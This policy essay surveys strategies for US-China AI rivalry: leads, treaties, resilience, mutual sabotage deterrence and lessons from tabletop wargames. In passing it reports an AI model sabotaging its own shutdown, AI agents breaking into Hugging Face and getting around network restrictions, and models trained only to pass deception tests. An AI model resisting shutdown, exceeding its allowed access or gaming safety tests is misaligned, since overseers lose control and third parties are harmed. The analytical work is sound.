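Competition within the United States is a bigger difficulty. An American company might be nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer but only two months ahead of its nearest American rival. If it paused for nine months, it would lose its customers to that rival after two. Using the whole national lead would require all the American companies to pause together. Only the government could make them do that, and the Trump administration has chosen to let them regulate themselves.

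Advocates of a lead do not always plan to use it to slow down for safety, either. In Anthropic's favourable version of 2028, the American lead is still growing, whereas it would shrink if companies were slowing down. Dodge and Hochberg want to go as fast as possible and do not claim that this would allow more time for safety. They do cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged an attempt to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the testers had told it to allow the shutdown. Their remedy for a sophisticated AI is a better one, which would be of little help if the better one also resisted shutdown.

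A lead therefore makes caution possible but not necessarily likely. The argument holds only if a domestic law requires the leading companies to slow down, but most of its supporters have concentrated on export controls.

### A large lead as a reason for and against a deal

If the United States has a large lead over another country, the obvious conclusion is that it has little to gain from a treaty with that country. If the lead is also growing, American negotiators will get better terms by waiting.

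But a lead also gives a country room to slow down. In *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (American Enterprise Institute, September 2026), Hal Brands argues that the United States could slow down as long as it secures matching restraint from China. A large lead also makes cheating less dangerous. Suppose both countries agree to stop, but China secretly continues at half its normal speed. It would need 18 months to close a nine-month gap but only four months to close a two-month gap, so inspectors would have more time to find the secret project if the United States started further ahead.

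The lead also gives the United States bargaining power. Anthropic thinks talks with China have the best prospects when the American advantage is large. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any pacing deal that would keep it permanently in second place, so he wants the United States to be ready to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. If Salib is right about China, American strength can bring China into negotiations, but a deal that preserved the full American lead would fail, so the United States would have to offer part of the lead in return for Chinese restraint.

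Waiting has its own risks. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control over the key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, so that control loses value as a bargaining chip. If China expected to lose for good, it might also sabotage American data centres before then.

### Resilience instead of limits

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject the assumption, shared by many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics, that the capability of the best model decides what happens to society. They agree that AI will be transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects on society will come slowly because people and organisations change slowly. AI may soon find many promising drugs, for example, but patients will still wait years for clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor first made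 this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can gain valuable time, but they object to treating it as the main way to keep society safe. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defence, with resilience at the centre because governments have neglected it most.

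This is a serious challenge to treaties, though Kapoor and colleagues are arguing against more than treaties. An agreement between Washington and Beijing does nothing to stop a criminal who has already downloaded a model. A hospital with separate backups and well-maintained software is safer from that criminal, from a state that breaks the treaty, and from an AI agent that has escaped its owner's control. The hospital can take these precautions without a foreign government's permission, and they still work if the treaty collapses.

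In the RAND Corporation paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience is also a way to compete. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that when the parts of a complex system depend closely on one another, small failures combine in unforeseen ways, and no safety device can prevent all of them. Companies are now adding unpredictable AI agents to such systems. Only one in five firms in a survey of AI adopters said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Jackson therefore expects frequent accidents, most of them far short of a catastrophe, and judges a country's success by its benefits from AI minus the damage from accidents.

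In an invented example, one country gets advanced AI two years before another. Each earns $1 trillion a year from it, but the first loses 60% of that to accidents and the second only 20%. The first keeps $400 billion a year and the second $800 billion, so the second country's total catches up four years after the first country started and is higher from then on. If Jackson is right, the advocates of a lead are pursuing only an early advantage.

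The resilience argument depends on having time to adapt, but adoption is not slow everywhere. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is entering the core of American critical infrastructure faster than operators can protect it. Anthropic expects armed forces to deploy new capabilities within weeks. AI can also do harm without being adopted by its target. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents did not depend on Hugging Face having adopted them.

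Resilience also means recovering from damage, which is impossible after extinction. Jackson deliberately focuses on futures between abundance and cataclysm, where a country can learn from its accidents. Someone who expects a superintelligence to seize control will consider better backups irrelevant. For the dangers in between, such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases, limits complement resilience because they give defenders more time to prepare before attackers get a new capability.

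### Incumbents, central power and delay

A treaty would also have drawbacks if everyone obeyed it. Rules that only rich companies can follow protect those companies from competition. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan for legislation as "regulatory capture" on these grounds. A $25 million testing programme is trivial for a developer that spends billions but would ruin one that has raised $30 million. Rules usually exempt small developers by setting a high threshold, but the MIRI draft cannot do this because it requires approval for training runs as small as a hundredth of the size it bans. Under a halt, the companies with the best existing models could keep selling them without fear of a better newcomer. But they would lose the future models that justify their enormous investments, so it is far from clear that they would profit overall.

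An international authority with power over the world's chips could do greater harm. It might favour the states that ran it, or shut down data centres to punish a political opponent. Dodge and Hochberg already suspect China of proposing a World AI Cooperation Organization so that it can write the rules and gain access to foreign technology. They recall that some of the technology and trained staff that countries shared under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme ended up in nuclear weapons projects. Anthropic's point about repression also applies, because an authority with AI enforcers would depend less on the loyalty of human enforcers.

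Supporters of a treaty can reduce this danger by dividing the authority's powers. Inspectors could count chips and report violations without owning any advanced AI, and the member states could still decide the penalties. That would make the authority slower to act against cheating. Supporters can also point out that the winner of a race would have even more power and no other members to restrain it. This reply is convincing if superintelligence would make its owner dominant, but if it would give only a moderate advantage, several competing powers may be safer than one authority over all of them.

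Finally, waiting would delay the benefits of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who go on to reject the racing view, present the argument that AI that did what people wanted could cure diseases and make everyone richer, and that it is better to have these things sooner. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths (an invented figure), each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. With a world population of about eight billion, a ten-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, even without counting future generations. Someone who puts that chance at 10% would need the ten years to remove less than a tenth of the danger, while someone who puts it at 0.1% could not justify a two-year delay even if it removed all the danger.

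This calculation probably overstates the harm from delay. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about clinical trials, many of the cures would arrive late even without a delay. People could also keep using today's models under the MIRI draft, and they would get better ones throughout most of the 2030s under Plan A.

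## The case for restraint without a treaty

A government that distrusts treaties has alternatives to racing. It could threaten to sabotage a rival's most dangerous AI projects, promise not to attack them, prepare its own society for whatever the rival builds, or agree with other leading powers on a few narrow rules. Some of these policies conflict, especially over whether data centres should be easy or hard to attack.

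### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that great powers hold one another back by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and Schmidt used to run Google. They named the policy mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restated the reasoning and answered critics:

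1. A state that alone had superintelligence could overpower every rival. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too. Either way, they cannot afford to let it finish.
2. They are able to stop it. Frontier AI needs data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories guard their secrets poorly, and the supply of the best chips is fragile.
3. Each side therefore threatens to disrupt the other's project, beginning with covert interference in training runs and moving up to open cyberattacks and missile strikes.
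4. The main trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the likeliest way for one country to leap ahead, and a likely way to lose control.
5. A government that expects to lose its project before completion has less reason to start it.

For the threat to work, each government must be able to detect whether its rival has started a recursion, and to attack the machines if it has. At first, governments would rely on spies and hackers. Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to discuss what would provoke an attack, to avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that look like an escalation, and eventually to admit inspectors. The simplest form of MAIM needs no treaty, but the more stable forms include verification.

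Staying vulnerable to attack has drawbacks. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that a government that prefers MAIM to a race should build data centres far from towns and military bases, so that an attack kills fewer people, and should stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. But weaker cybersecurity also makes theft easier, and *Superintelligence Strategy* itself calls for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. If governments blocked cyberattacks and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think would be dangerously unstable.

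### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear deterrence works because waiting is safe. A simple equation in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why. Suppose a first strike succeeds with probability π and is then worth V to the attacker. If it fails, retaliation costs the attacker D. The attack has an upfront cost of I. The attacker breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so the prize must be worth at least:

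V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile if the prize is at least about 12. With a 10% chance, the prize must be at least 910. A country with well-hidden missiles keeps π low and can afford to wait. Waiting is dangerous in the paper's model of a race to AGI, because the loser cannot strike back and shares the ruin if the winner fails to control its AI. Under MAIM, a country that had fallen behind could wait more safely, because it could still stop the leader.

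Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter countries as nuclear weapons do. They list seven conditions behind nuclear deterrence and argue that sabotage of AI clearly meets none of them. A missile launch is unmistakable, visible in time to respond, and traceable to the country responsible. The victim's own missiles will survive the attack and reach their targets. Warheads do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this.

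Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, because MAIM works by pre-emption, not retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A state that disables a project before it is finished does not need weapons that can survive a first strike, and the fear of sabotage can deter even if nobody can identify the saboteur. This removes the conditions about retaliation and tracing, but the saboteur must still know when to act, and the sabotage must still succeed.

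### Unclear triggers and doubtful sabotage

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticized MAIM on both points in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They saw no obvious threshold at which to strike, and doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive an attack would have to be. But automation inside a laboratory advances gradually and is harder to see than a national blackout. Even METR, with its wide access to Anthropic, called it only plausible that the July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and a foreign intelligence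 service would probably know less.

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis adds that the proposal is circular. Its supporters expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a government needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. He would set the threshold for sabotage much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of compute, which outsiders can monitor. This change would also delay some of AI's benefits and bring MAIM close to the treaty that MIRI later drafted.

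Sabotage might achieve little. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. Developers who discover that someone has corrupted a training run can go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them. The RAND critics argue that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory with missiles unless it used nuclear weapons.

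Rehman and colleagues also question whether a credible threat would deter anyone. A country loses its AI programme whether it gives in or carries on and suffers a successful attack, so it may as well carry on and hope that the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a country that carried on would also have to fortify its data centres and face further escalation. A country would have a better reason to give in if its rival stopped too, but then the two countries would have something very like a treaty.

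### The danger of preventive war

The RAND critics most fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively and a mistake could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute this danger to the race itself. They argue that frightened states would consider attacking even without MAIM, which at least gives them smaller steps to take first.

They are right that the fear would exist without the doctrine. But they also want governments to become more accepting of attacks on AI projects, which would make it easier for a leader who wrongly believed a rival was about to win to justify a strike. The small steps may also escalate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China could risk nuclear war even with a cyberattack on an American data centre, and might prefer to risk American dominance instead.

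Delaney later estimated the probability of each step in the argument. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gave a 60% chance that China would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and, if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show how a series of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. MAIM could still be worth preparing for, since it might happen whether or not anyone recommends it.

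### Restraint and resilience

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps rather than a sudden leap. It would arrive earlier in some fields than in others, and many of the gains would take years to turn into weapons or products. There would then be no single moment at which one country gained total power, or at which an attack could prevent that. He is more worried about a growing series of separate dangers, such as engineered diseases and AI systems that escape control.

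Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would gather as much intelligence as possible about foreign AI programmes, and would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make its society and its AI industry harder to damage. Mazarr proposes hiding, dispersing and fortifying data centres, the opposite of what MAIM requires. He argues that Cold War stability depended on each side knowing that it could not win by striking first.

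Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar position in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They focus on avoiding disaster whatever course the AGI race takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down.

Protecting data centres in this way could make a later treaty harder, since inspectors would have more trouble finding chips that a government had hidden. A promise not to attack also wouldn't make anyone's AI safer. If recursive self-improvement did produce a sudden leap, Mazarr's plan would leave the trailing country with few ways to respond.

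Fearon's contribution to the volume by Kreps and colleagues gives a reason to be less afraid of a sudden leap in AI. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win the auction. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. If AGI does not change this, a country can survive being second to AGI and has little reason to start a preventive war.

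But Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash military commanders, and he takes no position on AI systems that themselves threaten security. His argument is therefore a reason to worry less about an American or Chinese victory, but not about losing control of AI.

### Why promises are hard to believe

A country's promise of restraint would have to hold even after the country became strong enough to break it safely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could promise not to use advanced AI to threaten another country's survival. A public pledge would put the United States' reputation at stake, but a country that dominated the world might not care about that. The next president might also have different goals.

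Spending money on goodwill would do little to show that a government is peaceful, because an aggressive one has at least as much reason to calm its rivals until its AI is ready. Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit that the United States would forfeit if it broke its word, though the gains from domination might exceed any deposit. Developers could also train AI to refuse to help violate other countries' sovereignty, but nobody can yet make such refusals reliable, and foreign governments would struggle to check them.

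These problems are most severe if China is certain that the United States will gain total dominance and wants to use it. In practice China would be unsure. Suppose, for illustration, that its leaders see a 50% chance that AI can bring such dominance, a 50% chance that the United States would then achieve it first, and a 40% chance that the United States would use it to destroy the Chinese state. The combined chance of destruction is 10%. An imperfect American promise of restraint could still help. If it cut the last figure to 20%, the combined chance would fall to 5%, which might be low enough to make an attack look like the greater risk.

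In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller makes the less demanding suggestion that the leading country should stop exaggerating what AGI will do for its armed forces. He notes that this is difficult because AI companies attract investment by exaggerating.

### Narrow rules among the leaders

Members of the "cartel" that Vaynman and Volpe propose could give their military AI a cryptographic mark, or run it on separate hardware and isolated networks. Inspectors could then identify a military system without learning all its secrets.

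Companies might accept such rules for commercial reasons. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. But Vaynman and Volpe think the cartel could hold only if cheating in secret gave a small, brief advantage and reaching AGI first did not let a country eliminate its adversaries. The idea therefore suits the future that Fearon and Mazarr expect but would fail in the one that Hendrycks and Khoja fear. It would also do little about loss of control in civilian laboratories.

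### Which safety knowledge rivals can share

The most modest proposals are hotlines between officials, prompt notices of AI incidents, and exchanges of safety methods. They are compatible with almost every policy described so far, since even a government that planned to sabotage its rival would want a way to warn it first.

Unlike setting up a hotline, sharing safety methods may give away technology. Mueller warns that sharing technology can reduce a rival's suspicion while increasing its strength. It is therefore useful to ask how much a piece of knowledge would help the recipient build more capable AI.

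| Knowledge | How it makes both sides safer | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | The other side can avoid the same failure, and is less likely to mistake it for an attack | Knowledge of weak points that the sender has not yet repaired |
| Ways to isolate AI agents during tests | Fewer agents reach foreign networks | Better protection for its own projects, including from sabotage |
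| Tests for deception or resistance to shutdown | Both sides can recognise the same warning signs | A way to train models merely to pass the tests |
| Tests for help with biological weapons | Both sides can tell which models need stronger safeguards | Dangerous details, if the questions themselves contain them |
| Training methods that make AI follow instructions | Fewer systems disobey their owners | More useful commercial and military AI |

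Incident reports and isolation methods are the best information to share first. When OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions in 2026, an account of how they did it could have helped a Chinese laboratory close the same gaps without teaching it how to train a stronger agent. The sender could give only a short warning at first, then share the details after repairing its own systems. For biological tests, governments could share the procedure and the results but keep the questions secret.

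Training methods are the hardest safety techniques to justify sharing. Developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to teach it to refuse dangerous requests, but the same technique makes the model better at the tasks its users want done. A government might still share such a method if it feared an uncontrolled Chinese or American system more than a capable one.

### Do small steps lead to larger ones?

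Patell and Guest argue that regular talks create the relationships and channels that governments need to negotiate more demanding commitments, although private assurances require almost no sacrifice and so prove little by themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja think pressure has to come first, because wary rivals will not accept a halt until they can detect violations and stop them. They argue that the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to build the inspection system that a treaty needs.

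Vaynman and Volpe cite as a precedent the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control nuclear exports. They say it began with a focus on fair commercial competition and later addressed the spread of weapons. But the group formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, so security was a concern from the start, which weakens the example.

Cold War history is also inconclusive. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in August. But both agreements followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the crisis may explain the treaty better than the hotline does. The Soviet arsenal also kept growing until the 1980s.

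Small steps could also replace larger ones. A government under pressure to limit AI could point to its hotline as proof that it was already acting, and the pressure might fade.

Better evidence would come from what governments do once a channel exists. If small steps are leading to larger ones, a government might report a serious failure that nobody else had discovered, delay a model because of a foreign warning, or let foreign experts run tests in its laboratories. A government that only wanted to look cooperative would be less likely to do these things, because each requires it to give something up. Officials who had agreed on how to describe an incident might later agree on how to count chips.

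If small steps are replacing larger ones, incident notices will contain only what newspapers have already printed, and the agenda for talks will stay the same while AI becomes more capable. Ministers will cite the talks when they refuse to discuss limits, and spending on verification research will stagnate. If a larger agreement comes only after a disaster, and countries with no earlier channel reach one just as quickly, the small steps probably contributed little.

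## What happened in 43 games of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which teams play the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies in a race to build advanced AI. It began in 2017 as a three-person role-play at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. That first attempt "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to the British Council's *Intelligence Rising* (2026), a 2026 film of the same name shows a wargame by Marc Warner, who is not one of the exercise's designers.

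*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, *Futures*, 2025) reports lessons from 43 games and almost 200 hours of play. In most of these games the players raced, and the few treaties they signed usually broke down.

### The rules

The American company is usually Microsoft or Alphabet, which owns Google, and the Chinese one is Tencent or Baidu. A turn represents two years and takes about half an hour, and a game covers roughly a decade in four hours.

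Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and decides what its AI researchers will work on. It can take almost any policy action. A government might offer a treaty, blockade a port or hack a laboratory, and a company might lobby Congress or hire a rival's scientists. Teams choose without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator then works out all the results together. Teams can keep research secret. According to the players' slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, they can also hide one policy action but must make the other public. Because teams get only two policy actions, an American president who uses one to win an election and the other to defend Taiwan has none left for AI safety that turn.

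The researchers advance along a "technology tree", a chart showing which discoveries make others possible. It has two branches, one for AI that handles language and models the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error. Each branch has several levels, the highest of which leads to radically transformative AI (RTAI), which can change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. RTAI can be either an AGI that pursues its own goals or a broad set of AI services that together can do as much. Discoveries along the way bring money and power but also create "concerns", harmful side effects that players can use actions to reduce.

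Teams have scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military strength), cyber power and budget. The facilitator settles most actions with six-sided dice, and each die succeeds on a five or a six. The United States holds an election every second turn, and the result depends on dice rolls adjusted for unemployment, foreign interference and the state of the economy. A separate score for global stability starts at 7 out of 10.

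The game can end in four ways:

- A team wins if it develops RTAI safely.
- A team also wins if one of its four scores stays three points above everyone else's for a full turn.
- Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero.
- Everyone loses if a team develops RTAI without adequate safety measures.

Each team that finishes an RTAI system makes its own dice roll to determine whether the system is safe. The facilitator has to judge how much the safety work done so far should count.

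These rules assume that RTAI can kill everyone and that a safe one brings victory, both of which are disputed for real AI. The games can therefore show what people do when they accept these assumptions, but not whether advanced AI would really be dangerous or whether the first country to build it would dominate the others.

### The players and the records

The 43 games took place between September 2020 and July 2024. Five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Each of these had 20 to 60 participants. The rest were for existing groups: seven university courses, seven think tanks or charities, six other training courses, six student groups, four AI companies, three academic groups, two insurers and three others. These smaller games usually had 8 to 12 players, in teams of two or three.

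In at least 10 of the 43 games, most players already worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training to do so. At most four games had nobody from either group. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list 21 of the games under Britain, seven under the United States and eight as fully remote. They list only one under an Asian country, and it was for a group in Singapore.

Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran the games, sometimes together. Avin facilitated 20, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing the main events, but did so for only 17 of the 43. About a quarter of the games also had a report to the client. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any of the games, gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. The three facilitators then separately listed what they had learned,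 and grouped their answers on a virtual whiteboard in a session that Saeri led.

The results are therefore the shared impressions of three people. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use words such as "often" and "a few" to describe how common most events were, so readers cannot calculate how much a treaty improved the odds of a good ending.

### How the races broke down

A common pattern of trouble began with the companies and ended with an attack by the side that was behind. A game could skip some of the steps, but they recurred often enough for the facilitators to recognise them.

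**The companies raced.** When all research was public, the two companies almost always began to compete for the next discovery. They poached each other's scientists and favoured research that would attract more talent or speed up later work. They also spent a lot of time telling both governments how important AI safety was. But as RTAI came closer, companies that wanted it put most of their researchers into making AI more capable, and either left safety until the very end or tried to get governments to pay for it.

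The governments reacted slowly. Some players were still drafting rules on misinformation when the companies were already automating jobs on a large scale or pursuing RTAI. Even governments that acted firmly on safety at the start sometimes turned to other matters later. By the fourth turn, about eight years into the story, global stability had typically dropped from 7 to 2 or 3, mainly because of unaddressed side effects of AI and hostile acts between the United States and China. At that level, a couple of serious mistakes could end the game for everyone. The facilitators set the stability score themselves, so the drop reflects their view of how much damage the players had done.

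American elections made matters worse. The American team sometimes used both its actions to help its party win, and a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted any agreement the team had made. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), Gruetzemacher said that the race was very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. Players had widely varying ideas of how a Republican president would act, though, so this part of the result depends heavily on who played the role.

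**Two national blocs formed.** Players on the Chinese government and company teams often sat at the same table and planned together without being told to. American officials had to persuade their companies to cooperate, often by offering something in return, such as lighter regulation. In quite a few games, a company agreed to build autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources. American companies also acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did.

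Theft of trained models or secret methods was among the most common events in the games. Governments mostly used hackers, but they also bribed employees. Late in the game, one bloc surprisingly often led in AI while the other led in cyber power, so a successful theft could wipe out a lead that had taken hours to build. Some players discovered only in the last turn that they had neglected their security and that a rival now had their system.

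Partly for this reason, several teams often reached RTAI in the final turn. That was more dangerous than one team reaching it, because a single unsafe system could ruin the result for everyone. Suppose three teams each have a system with an independent 80% chance of being safe. The chance that all three are safe is about 51%. If shared safety research raised each system's chance to 95%, the combined chance would be about 86%. A trailing team that steals a capable model without the safety work behind it lowers the combined chance.

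As RTAI approached, governments often tried to nationalise their companies or form partnerships with them. China usually found this easier. In the American partnerships, the company often kept the final decision about whether to deploy RTAI, while the government provided military protection.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues think nationalisation is the most effective way to coordinate the developers, especially if an international agreement supports it. Some of China's advantage in nationalising came from how the researchers ran the game. An American attempt had to pass extra checks that represented opposition in Congress or a lawsuit by the company. The games did not test this assumption about American politics, though it may be reasonable. The rest of China's advantage came from the players, since the Chinese government and company teams had usually been working together long before any formal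 takeover.

**The governments negotiated in a hurry.** They often began talks once both realised how close RTAI was, but they rarely had time to find terms both could accept. The designers added to the time pressure by making AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, partly so that world politics would still look familiar at the end of a game. They were later surprised to find that real AI had advanced at a pace closer to the game's than to their forecasts.

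**Someone usually cheated.** In only a few games did the players agree to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly. The facilitator could then ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and indicated how easy cheating would be, based on how much effort the parties had put into verification. At least one team usually defected, and it had enough researchers for the defection to matter. In one game, the team playing Microsoft signed a treaty that barred it from advancing the most capable AI until all the safety research was complete, then secretly continued the work.

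A treaty with several independent parties is fragile even if each of them is fairly reliable. Suppose that two governments and two companies sign, and that each has an 80% chance of complying, whatever the others do. (These figures are also invented.) The chance that all four comply is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At 95% each, it would be about 81%. If the governments controlled their companies so closely that there were effectively two parties, the chance of full compliance would be 64% even at 80% each. This may be why Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought nationalisation helped.

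The secret question may have encouraged cheating by reminding every team that it could defect unseen, though real governments would hardly need the reminder. More importantly, the facilitators do not report how often teams defected under strong verification and how often under weak, so we cannot use their results to determine how much inspection a treaty would need.

In quite a few games, the losing bloc attacked the leader to stop it from completing radically transformative AI (RTAI). For example, China and Tencent might launch a joint cyberattack on Alphabet to halt its research or steal the result. China sometimes attacked because two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. In a few games, someone used nuclear weapons.

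Fighting never improved the outcome of a game. It destroyed data centres, left researchers dead or unavailable, and gave the survivors a reason to rush their systems into use. In around a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan to seize its chip factories, which slowed AI research, especially in the West, but did not stop it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also noticed that hidden cyber power could be more destabilising than a military build-up, perhaps because everyone could see the build-up.

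These attacks are evidence against the idea that threatening sabotage can hold rivals back. Leaders kept going despite the danger, so rivals carried out attacks that the threat alone was supposed to make unnecessary. However, the players had not agreed in advance on what would provoke an attack, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider such an agreement essential. The games are therefore better evidence about improvised sabotage than about their full proposal.

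### Stopping early and stopping late

Players who paused before they reached RTAI often avoided a catastrophe, but no team that had RTAI delayed its deployment because of an immediate safety concern. The facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game, and many of the players worked on AI safety or were training to.

A team that pauses early gives up a discovery it might not have made anyway, and it still has time to ask the others to pause too. But a team that already has RTAI may be one dice roll from victory, and if it waits, a rival could finish first, steal the system or attack. Waiting would protect both the team and its rivals from an unsafe system, but the team would lose its lead.

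The game makes waiting even less attractive than it would be in reality. RTAI usually arrives in the final turn, so the session ends before a team could spend two more years on testing and then launch more safely. A real company could also postpone a release by a few weeks, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it gave Mythos Preview to selected partners first. But that decision was much easier, because nobody thought the model would bring victory over every other country and company.

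This result counts against the plan, described earlier, of keeping a comfortable lead and slowing down at the most dangerous stage, because that plan relies on the leader to make a choice that no team made. A team with a larger lead might have behaved differently, since it would have had less to fear from waiting, but the facilitators do not compare large leads with small ones. Still, if several hours of play with no real money or power at stake led people who worried about AI to take the risk, it would be unwise to expect more restraint from a company with investors or a president facing an election. An agreement that has to hold at the last moment would probably need to take the decision away from the leading team beforehand.

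Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that early pauses were "perhaps less realistic". A player who pauses only gives up an interesting move, while a real company would lose billions of dollars. We can therefore learn less from the games about whether leaders would agree to pause than about the trouble they could avoid if they did.

### What the better endings had in common

Good outcomes were most likely when the players recognised the size of the problem early, built trust over several years of game time, and eventually signed an agreement with strong verification that covered companies as well as states. Working together on safety research, publishing the results and adopting common rules also helped.

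In almost every game, at least one team became an advocate for AI safety, sometimes halfway through, though a few of these teams may simply have wanted the soft power it brought. The advocate often made deployment safer but could not guarantee a good ending. A treaty could not guarantee one either, because even if everyone kept their promises until they were highly confident that RTAI was safe, the last step was typically still a roll of the dice.

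The least obvious condition was a promise that every state would keep its independence after RTAI arrived. The facilitators had watched games in which the leading side did excellent safety work and the world still ended up at war, because the other side believed the AI would obey its owners and was afraid of those owners. Players generally assumed that an American system would spread Western values and a Chinese one Chinese values, so a country about to lose the race expected to live under its rival's system for good and could see attacking as self-defence.

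An invented example shows why better safety work does not remove this fear. Suppose a trailing country thinks its rival's RTAI is 90% likely to be safe, but that there is a 50% chance the rival would use a safe one to end the country's independence. The country then has a 45% chance of surviving as an independent state if it waits. If it thinks attacking would give it a 60% chance, it will attack. Making the AI perfectly safe would raise its chance of surviving by waiting to only 50%, so it would still attack. A promise that cut the chance of the rival ending its independence from 50% to 10% would raise its chance of surviving by waiting to 81%, even if the AI were no safer.

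The facilitators live in Britain and the United States and say they are strongly committed to Western values. But over the years, this experience made them more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially under an agreement that protected the independence of Western states, because they thought that would be far better than a global catastrophe. Players representing China also tended to give safe AI a high priority, so in games that China won, the teams had often reduced the technical risks as far as they could.

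The promise would be hard to negotiate. Democracies would have to accept that authoritarian governments could last indefinitely, and vice versa. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of a Chinese promise to let Western countries develop their own RTAI, perhaps with some restrictions. China might later not want such powerful, uncensored systems in foreign hands. A state that wants its neighbour's territory has a further reason to object. The facilitators mention Russia, Taiwan and the two Koreas as cases in which the parties do not even agree on whose independence the promise should protect. Once China had RTAI, other countries would also need a way to verify and enforce its promise.

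The facilitators often saw games fail without such a guarantee and concluded that one was often necessary. This is a reasonable inference about why players attacked, but weaker evidence that a guarantee would have stopped them, because treaties were rare and players often broke them.

### Did cooperation cause the good endings?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that good outcomes almost always require coordination between rivals. This conclusion follows partly from the game's rules. If unsafe AI makes everyone lose and conflict lowers global stability, players who cooperate on safety and avoid wars will do better. Cooperation would have looked much worse if the designers had written a game in which a long pause allowed a secret project to overtake everyone.

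The rules let the players choose whether to cooperate, so their failure to do so is more informative. Most of them raced even though they knew that an unsafe system would make everyone lose.

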